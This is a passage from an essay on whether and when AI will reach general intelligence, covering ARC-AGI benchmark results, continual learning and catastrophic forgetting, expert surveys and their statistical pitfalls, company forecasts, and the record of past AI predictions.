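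ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on action efficiency, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines as the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first meeting it. For each level, the calculation is

score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

On ARC-AGI-3, a system that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 scores 1%, not 10%, so trying everything leads to a low score. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. The best launch score listed in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

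The foundation reviewed 160 recorded attempts that spring to see what went wrong. In one game, the player has to reproduce a picture by turning a container and pouring paint. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had found how to turn the container by its fourth move and how to pour by its sixth, but never combined the two actions into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves acting on that mistake.

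By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could finish all six levels of the paint game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarising old material when space ran short. The official set-up had discarded the reasoning after every move. Across the whole test, these settings raised the model's score from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings as fair, since OpenAI hadn't designed them for the test and any customer could use them.

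In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at maximum reasoning effort the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten first-time players, which The Decoder described at launch, but Astra also used about half as many moves as the median on average. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people, but it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

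Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. Even if it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, that would be about $139 a game, compared with the roughly $13 that the foundation paid people for each game they attempted. The foundation puts the human cost at less than a tenth of a cent when it counts only the brain's energy use, priced as electricity.

### A real gap or a moving standard

One can read this history as a series of real discoveries. Each version contained tasks that ordinary people could do and the best AI systems couldn't, and closing the gap took new methods, not just larger models. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet saying in April 2026 that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. When Astra reached 99.9%, the foundation called it meaningful progress but not AGI. This was consistent with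 its warning at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal.

On the less flattering reading, the foundation keeps choosing tests that current models fail, so a gap will always appear to exist. In early 2027 it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test the ability to invent new ideas, something many people also find hard. A system can also score well on a test by using methods that suit its format. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million weights, trained on ARC puzzles alone in about four hours. It solved about 76% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1 but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and it can't hold a conversation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

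Leading models may also have been trained on ARC-style tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours without being told it. Claude Opus 5, which set the ARC-AGI-3 record of 30.2% in July, came out after the test's format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a Witness game combined rules in an unusual way.

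Both readings are partly right. The gaps existed, but a test can't show how many other gaps remain if it was chosen because machines fail it. How quickly the gaps closed is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system passed 85%, ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. It is now hard to argue that deep learning systems can't learn quickly in an unfamiliar setting.

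Chollet's full definition is harder to satisfy than his benchmark. Action efficiency counts the moves a model makes in a new game but not the vast amount of text, code and practice it was trained on beforehand. For this reason, Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, considers learning from few examples unsolved, and trains small networks on about a thousand puzzles without using a language model. People don't start from nothing either, so it isn't obvious how to compare them fairly with models. But to judge whether a machine can take on a new job, we need to know how quickly it learns the job, not how it was prepared.

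### Why deployed models stop learning

When a model learns to play an ARC game, what it works out is held in its context, the material it can draw on while producing an answer. Its weights don't change, so after the game ends it would have to learn the game again unless it had its notes. Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience after training, in a way that lasts and doesn't erase earlier skills.

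Companies have practical reasons to freeze a model's weights before release. Millions of people share the same weights, so if every conversation changed them, one user's secrets could turn up in another's answers. Users could also deliberately teach the model bad habits, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day of its release in 2016. Safety tests would also go out of date, because the model would keep changing after testers had examined it. Giving each customer a separate set of weights would avoid some of these problems but would cost more.

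A technical problem would remain, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network estimates the price of a taxi per kilometre as

price = s + n × (1 at night, 0 by day)

The network estimates the price per kilometre as s by day and s + n at night. Daytime trips cost €2 a kilometre, and after training on them alone the network has s = 2 and n = 0. Engineers then train it only on night trips, which cost €3 a kilometre. Both weights contribute equally to the error at night, so gradient descent raises them equally until they add up to 3, at s = 2.5 and n = 0.5. The night estimate is now right, but the daytime estimate has risen to €2.50. Setting s = 2 and n = 1 would have fitted both prices, but any two weights that add up to 3 fit the night trips equally well.

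Large networks spread each skill over many shared weights, so the same thing happens on a much larger scale. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989, after a network that had learned to add 1 to other numbers lost that ability while learning to add 2.

The simplest remedy is to keep mixing old examples with the new ones. In the taxi example, alternating day and night trips leads to the right weights. In 2017 DeepMind researchers tried another approach, elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. But replaying old examples takes storage and computation, and protecting too many weights makes it hard to learn anything new.

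### Substitutes for lasting learning

Developers mostly work around the problem by letting models read a long context, giving them files for storing notes, and releasing retrained models every few months.

A long context works well within a single project, since a model can use an instruction or correction it has just read without any change to its weights. But a long history takes more computation to process, and models can overlook details in it. A year of an employee's messages, meetings and documents may not fit in the context.

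Notes last longer, but the model has to predict what will matter later and put it into words. The ARC-AGI-3 results measure the resulting loss unusually directly. In the foundation's standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and at maximum effort it scored 62.7%. When it could also keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.6%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar gap, scoring 70.3% and 100%. Better record-keeping can recover some of the loss. According to Faisal, the system in the competition's winning paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, keeps a complete history of the model's observations and actions, which the model can search with code.

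Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that notes wouldn't be enough for most jobs. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. Nobody would learn to play that way, he wrote, however good the instructions became. When he tried using LLMs for work on his podcast, he found them competent at many small tasks, but he couldn't coach them over months as he would an employee. He thought this was the main reason they hadn't changed office work more, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

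The comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. A client's preferences or a company's filing rules are easier to write down, and an AI that reads them all before every task may apply them more consistently than a person would.

Retraining changes the model's weights, so it can teach skills that notes can't. However, it usually needs many examples, and the company decides what goes into it. A lesson that one accountant taught the model is unlikely to be in the next release, and it certainly won't be available the next day.

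### Sutton, Sutskever and Vinyals

Supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson," but he told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs were the wrong starting point. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In ordinary use, what happens next doesn't correct them, so they can't learn from being surprised. He also thinks the world is too big to train a system in advance on everything it will meet. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, as animals do, with no separate training stage.

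His point about training in advance is the stronger one, since reinforcement learning on mathematics and code already lets LLMs learn from results. Patel suggested in the interview that imitating people might be a good starting point for learning from experience, and the proofs of 2026 support his suggestion. But this learning from results also ends when the company releases the model.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, emphasised generalisation when he spoke to Patel two months later. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, only more so. This would explain why a model can excel on hard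 tests yet fix a bug by introducing another, then bring back the original when asked to fix the new one. He too cites the teenager who quickly learns to drive.

Sutskever thinks the field needs new research ideas as well as scale, but he doesn't conclude that neural networks are a dead end. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. He imagines it starting out like a very bright teenager, ready to learn any job, rather than knowing every job when it is released.

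Astra's results came less than a year later and count against the broadest version of his claim, because Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Opus 5's results on The Witness fit his comparison better, because the model did well on common kinds of puzzle and badly on an unusual combination. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, which builds LLMs itself, expressed a similar view in May 2026 when he said that learning from experience was still missing.

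### Scores by ability

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and a large group that included Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus tried to identify such gaps. They defined AGI as matching the cognitive breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities, based on a theory psychologists use to classify human abilities, and scored each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
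|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

The models' total score more than doubled in about two years, but their score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models to people with amnesia, who have to be told everything again each day. They see long contexts and searchable files as ways to compensate for the missing ability.

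These scores are over a year old, and newer models would do better on several rows. The equal weights are also a choice. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90 and seem close to AGI, even though a person who couldn't form new memories would be unable to hold most jobs. But employers care whether the work gets done, so a model that used searchable records to perform as though it remembered could meet a work-based definition of AGI while still scoring zero on memory storage.

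### A limit of deep learning or a gap within it

Neural networks trained by standard methods can lose their ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. They measured how well it learned each new task, not whether it remembered the old ones. In their ImageNet experiments, accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. This doesn't show that deep learning can't support continual learning, because other ways of training networks might avoid the problem.

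Continually resetting a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random values preserved the network's ability to learn. The modified system was still a deep network trained by gradient descent, so the failure came from the standard training method rather than from deep networks themselves.

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has a worked example in its context, the student attempts the task without it, and training moves the student's answers towards those the teacher would give. This makes a lasting change to the model's weights, so that it can do without an example what it could already do with one. The model learned new tasks better and forgot much less than with ordinary training on the same examples, and it could learn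 several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

Learning a few skills in succession falls far short of learning through a year in a job, where lessons are unlabelled, some are wrong, and nobody says when one task ends and the next begins. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't test that either, since each game ends within a few hundred or thousand moves and nothing learned has to be retained for longer. So the evidence favours a gap that deep learning can close over a permanent limit, but it doesn't show that today's companies are close to closing it. A method that works in the laboratory would still have to cope with the problems of privacy, manipulation and safety testing that led companies to keep the weights fixed.

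## What surveys of experts show

Researchers who agree about what today's systems can't do may still disagree about what will fix the problem and how long that will take. Several organisations have surveyed them, in some cases about the route to AGI and in others about the date.

### What AAAI asked about scaling

The best-known survey about the route to artificial general intelligence comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, chaired a panel of 24 researchers who worked on a report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and surveyed 475 others (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The report (AAAI, 2025) was published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About half were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

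*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The words "scaling up" and "current" narrow the question. A researcher who thinks deep networks need just one more good training method would answer "unlikely". So would LeCun, who wants to replace LLMs with another kind of deep network, and Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible. The 76% can therefore include people who disagree about whether deep learning is enough and whether AGI is possible at all.

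AAAI also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning. At least half was the answer of 61.8% (about 160 people), including 24.8% who said three quarters or more, while the other 38.2% said a quarter or less. This question was about reasoning, not AGI, and fewer people answered it. Respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, chose reasoning. Most of them said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, which may make them more attached to symbolic methods than their colleagues.

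The meaning of "half symbolic" is also unclear. When an LLM writes a program and a computer runs it, one could measure the symbolic share by lines of code, by computing time or by how much each part contributed to the success, and get three very different answers.

Even fewer people answered the questions on other topics: 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% is probably also a share of fewer people than the 475 mentioned in news reports.

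### From "scaling" to "deep learning"

News reports gradually widened the claim. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), from the news agency AFP, stayed close to the original wording. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* named language models in its headline, although the article was about existing AI systems in general. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% had doubts about scaling up LLMs. Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, on IBM's website, reported that most of the researchers believed deep learning alone wasn't enough.

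Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* went furthest, reporting that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence and that the vast majority had said no, with most calling for a heavy dose of symbolic AI. The article appears to merge two survey questions, one about scaling and one about reasoning. It also shows that experts still disagree, since Richard Sutton told its reporter that adding a more hand-crafted, symbolic element was probably a mistake.

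The AAAI survey result is evidence that researchers doubted scaling alone would lead to AGI. It doesn't show how many doubted that deep learning would be enough, because the question about AGI didn't separate scaling from deep learning.

The experts also answered when the outlook for AI was gloomier. Live Science wrote that benchmark scores had plateaued and that GPT-5 had not appeared. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, said that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Rossi told Brodsky that models could solve maths olympiad problems but still failed at simple arithmetic. GPT-5 came out that August, and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need.

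Whether this counts against the 76% depends on what they took "current approaches" to mean. Reasoning models already existed, and the AAAI report's chapter on reasoning cites one, DeepSeek-R1. If respondents had such models in mind, they underestimated what more of the same training would achieve. If they were thinking of larger pretraining runs, events have mostly supported them, because most of the progress came from new ways of training. Either way, they may have been judging systems that were already out of date. Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factual accuracy, said in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that perceptions of AI lag a year or two behind the technology, even among AI researchers.

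Researchers who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI may still expect AGI to arrive. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different things in mind. In the other survey, 76% thought more scaling probably wouldn't produce AGI. If both surveys were representative of the same population, at least 27% of it would hold both views, since 51% and 76% add up to 27 points more than 100%.

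### How three answers become a forecast

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined the term as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the one AI Impacts later set for HLMI.

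AI Impacts asks each person for only three numbers. Half give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The other half give the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fits a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averages all the curves.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Ana, asked for years, says 3, 10 and 23. Ben, asked for probabilities, says 3%, 11% and 30%. One simple gamma curve fits both of them closely:

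probability within t years = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

The number θ stretches the curve over time. It is 6 for Ana and 36 for Ben.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 85% | 11% | 48% |
| 22 | 88% | 13% | 50% |
| 40 | 99% | 30% | 65% |
| 60 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |

The combined forecast gives a 50% chance within 22 years. Neither Ana nor Ben would choose that date, and it is much earlier than the 35-year midpoint between their own 50% dates. Averaging probabilities gives Ana more influence here because she is nearly certain of early success, while the probability Ben gives it can't go below zero.

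Ben's 50% date, 60 years away, also depends on the shape of the gamma curve, because he said nothing about any time more than 40 years away. A lognormal curve, another common choice, would put the date several years later. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a belief that HLMI may never exist.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts' last two surveys produced these dates for a 50% chance:

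| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 104 years | 69 years |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, so it was reasonable for forecasts to change. But the predicted date moved by 13 years in little more than a year, which shows that it is sensitive to recent news, and there is little reason to think it had settled by October 2023.

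The gap between the rows is a bigger problem, because occupations consist of tasks and the two questions should therefore get similar answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 respondents to the HLMI question and 774 to the full automation question, so differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain the gap.

The question about full automation asked when machines "could be built" to do any occupation, so it was about feasibility, just as the HLMI question was. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some delay, but the question's wording doesn't support this reading. A more likely explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of whole jobs, such as a surgeon's or a head teacher's, including the parts nobody lists as tasks. The curves may also exaggerate the difference, because 2116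 was 93 years away and half of the respondents gave no answer about anything beyond 40 years.

Sarma and colleagues report that changing how the question is asked can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Effects this large suggest that many respondents had no settled forecast and made one up on the spot, guided by the question. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers took human-level machines seriously as a prospect for this century, but they give little reason to prefer 2047 to 2035 or 2070.

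### The expert panel in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

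The institute's headline describes 2050 as the median forecast, but that year applies only if AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply by 80%:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people, but reading "median 2050" as even odds by 2050 still gives a date several years too early.

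The panel questions the same people repeatedly. AI Impacts polls a new sample each time, so part of any change in its results could come from who replies. The institute compared forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The scale had 10 levels, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants moved by no more than one level, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI.

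The panel answered before AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, so its members might now give earlier dates. Some specialist forecasters have already changed their forecasts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster without needing people. But this is one group's forecast of a different milestone, so it can't replace a new survey.

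### Forecasting what panellists will say

The institute asks about agreement among panellists because someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and a vote is much easier than testing a system on nearly all the desk work in every profession. But questions of this type have caused problems.

In its first survey, in 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked respondents to predict what percentage of panellists would say each one best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the fastest scenario was 23%. The institute initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability.

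Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Her answer is 23%, although she gives rapid progress no chance. A second panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough that would lead everyone to choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. He might answer 23%, the average of the possible results, or 0%, the most likely one. A reader who saw only the 23% could not tell which panellist had given it. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to describe the figure as an expected share of panellists.

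Critics also complained that even the slowest scenario was ambitious, and that there was no option for less progress. It included robots in some homes that could load a dishwasher, and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A member of the research team answered that panellists were choosing the best match, so the slowest scenario also covered anything slower. That is logically correct, but calling this scenario "slow" may still have influenced what people considered normal.

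The 2026 question about AGI asks directly for the chance of a majority, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, but the answers are still forecasts of opinion. A panellist who expects a qualifying system in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it qualifies, should answer 2045. People already disagree about this: Chen and colleagues say that AGI exists, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say it doesn't. Panellists could also be impressed enough by a system to say it qualifies before anyone has tested it on every profession. Hardly any of the current panellists will be there to vote in the 2090s, so the later part of the forecast is about other people's opinions.

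### Who answers, and what they know

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed 18,459 people at working addresses, all of whom had published at leading machine-learning venues the year before. It offered $50 for taking part, after testing whether payment helped. Of these people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

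A low response rate does no harm if the people who reply think like those who don't. Suppose the 15% who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, and the rest would have given it 30%. The average for everyone would then be

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%

If the experts who didn't reply would also have said 50%, the survey would be exactly right for the whole group. The replies alone can't show how close to 50% their answers would have been.

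Some evidence suggests that people's views affect whether they reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI and a member of its 2025 panel, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. If other sceptics also declined, the survey would overstate the risk and probably how soon HLMI will come. AAAI's survey could have the opposite bias, since people annoyed by hype had a good reason to fill it in.

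Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey as the average person contacted. About 59% of those who did gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be extremely bad, compared with 58% of all participants. This is weak evidence that their lower response rate did not skew the results, because the comparison includes only people who replied and covers how dangerous HLMI would be, not when it will arrive.

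O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that such surveys treat AI researchers as though their work gave them special knowledge of the future, and that asking everyone for a prediction hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The second objection is a little unfair to AI Impacts, which publishes the anonymised answers as well as the average. The first is right about dates several decades away. Someone who trains image networks has a good sense of which methods work now, but no obvious advantage in predicting how much money investors will provide in the 2040s or when someone will solve continual learning.

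The superforecasters' median year was within three years of the experts', but this agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be, because both groups read much the same news. Superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled fairly soon, so their record may not carry over to forecasts about AGI.

### Forecasts from AI companies

Company leaders expect AGI much sooner than the panel's median expert, who in spring 2026 gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In early 2025, according to Barfield, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026. A year later, Sarma and colleagues counted leaders of the top laboratories among the forecasters who put AGI one to four years away. According to a Fortune headline in May 2026, Microsoft's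 AI chief expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months.

Some of this gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues' definition, which is close to OpenAI's, requires a system to do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. That is easier to meet than a definition that requires outperforming nine in ten professionals at almost all their desk work.

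The companies also need to justify their spending. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thinks even their warnings serve this purpose, because if a technology is too dangerous for anyone else to handle, customers depend on the company that has it. Russell told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake.

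This is a reason to discount what company leaders say in public, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. They see models months before anyone else, and know what their next training runs look like. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, offered Barfield a less cynical explanation: people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to join a company that is betting on them. A leader could therefore be sincere and still be a poor guide to what experts in general think.

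### Laboratories and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews with researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The interviews were mainly about whether AI would automate AI research, which is a narrower question than AGI but depends on many of the same abilities.

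Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to that point through step-by-step improvements, while academics more often named major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One PhD student, though, doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas those are. Fifteen of the 25, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder.

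Participants explained the divide in ways that were unflattering to both sides. A former company researcher said that people in the laboratories had watched one objection after another prove false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate.

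The interviews were anonymous, which weakens that last explanation. No investor would learn what a particular employee had said, yet the employees still mostly thought the path was clear. Self-selection and daily contact with like-minded colleagues both fit better. Some participants mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Every company participant reported regular discussions of AI that improves itself, and some said that their leaders encouraged these discussions.

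The four former employees had mixed views. Their answers should be especially informative, because they have seen the work from the inside and may have less reason to defend it. But four people are too few to learn much from, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in sociology that predicts that the people closest to a technology are the least certain about it. Field and colleagues' results don't fit that prediction if company researchers count as the closest. Neither study can settle the matter. More than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and found ten of those 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts that compare the groups.

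The workplace explains only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Since they also have the same access to unreleased models, they must differ in how they interpret the evidence. For example, when an agent finishes a day's programming, one researcher might expect agents to do other kinds of work soon, while a colleague might doubt it because no program can check much of that work.

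## How past predictions about AI have fared

Earlier AI forecasts offer one way to judge today's, and they have been wrong in both directions. The founders of AI research expected thinking machines far too soon, and people often cite their mistakes against anyone who now expects AGI soon. Some sceptics were just as wrong when they predicted what machines would not do.

### The early optimists

In a 1957 talk published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of AI's founders, made four predictions for the following ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the predictions. They thought that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" and that one would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also expected computers to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology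 to take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

Computers took forty years, not the predicted ten, to beat the world chess champion. A program proved a long-open conjecture in algebra in 1996, but computers proved nothing comparable to the theorems of 2026 before that year. Psychology did not develop as predicted, and the prediction about music is hard to score because it didn't say how many critics had to approve. Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an exchange of emails (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) and said he would make them again. He was good at predicting what computers would eventually do, but the dates made his predictions bold, and his date for chess was thirty years too early.

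Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He first published it in 1960, though people often date it to a 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. That is compatible with his prediction, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is bigger in other jobs. The prediction was wrong, since machines still couldn't do all human work twenty years later.

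Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but he denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. The article also gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and it describes a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as fit to explore the moon for months. The 1967 statement is therefore better evidence of what Minsky predicted.

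Between 1962 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed his forecast back by about 16 years. In 1959 he had guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine-led science in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994, give or take ten years.

Chalmers listed several later forecasts in 2010. The table adds them to the predictions by Simon and Minsky.

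| Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon (1960): machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Wrong |
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Wrong |
| Minsky (1967): the problem of AI substantially solved | Within a generation, or by about 1997 | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
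| Yudkowsky (1996): a singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence | 2021 | Wrong |
| Ray Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI | 2030 | Open |

Yudkowsky extrapolated the growth in computer speed and later marked his article as obsolete. The science fiction writer Vinge and the inventor Kurzweil could still prove right.

### Disappointment and funding cuts

Governments lost patience with AI several times. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine and that nobody was likely to soon. The government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to stop supporting AI research in all but two universities, and around the same time the US military's research agency reduced its spending on AI.

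Historians disagree about how deep this slump was. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field, called the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because companies were investing in expert systems, programs that applied hand-coded rules to one narrow job. One of these programs, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about such products rather than human-level machines. Researchers who remembered the earlier embarrassment coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, while the field was still well funded, to warn one another against promising too much.

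### Always twenty years away

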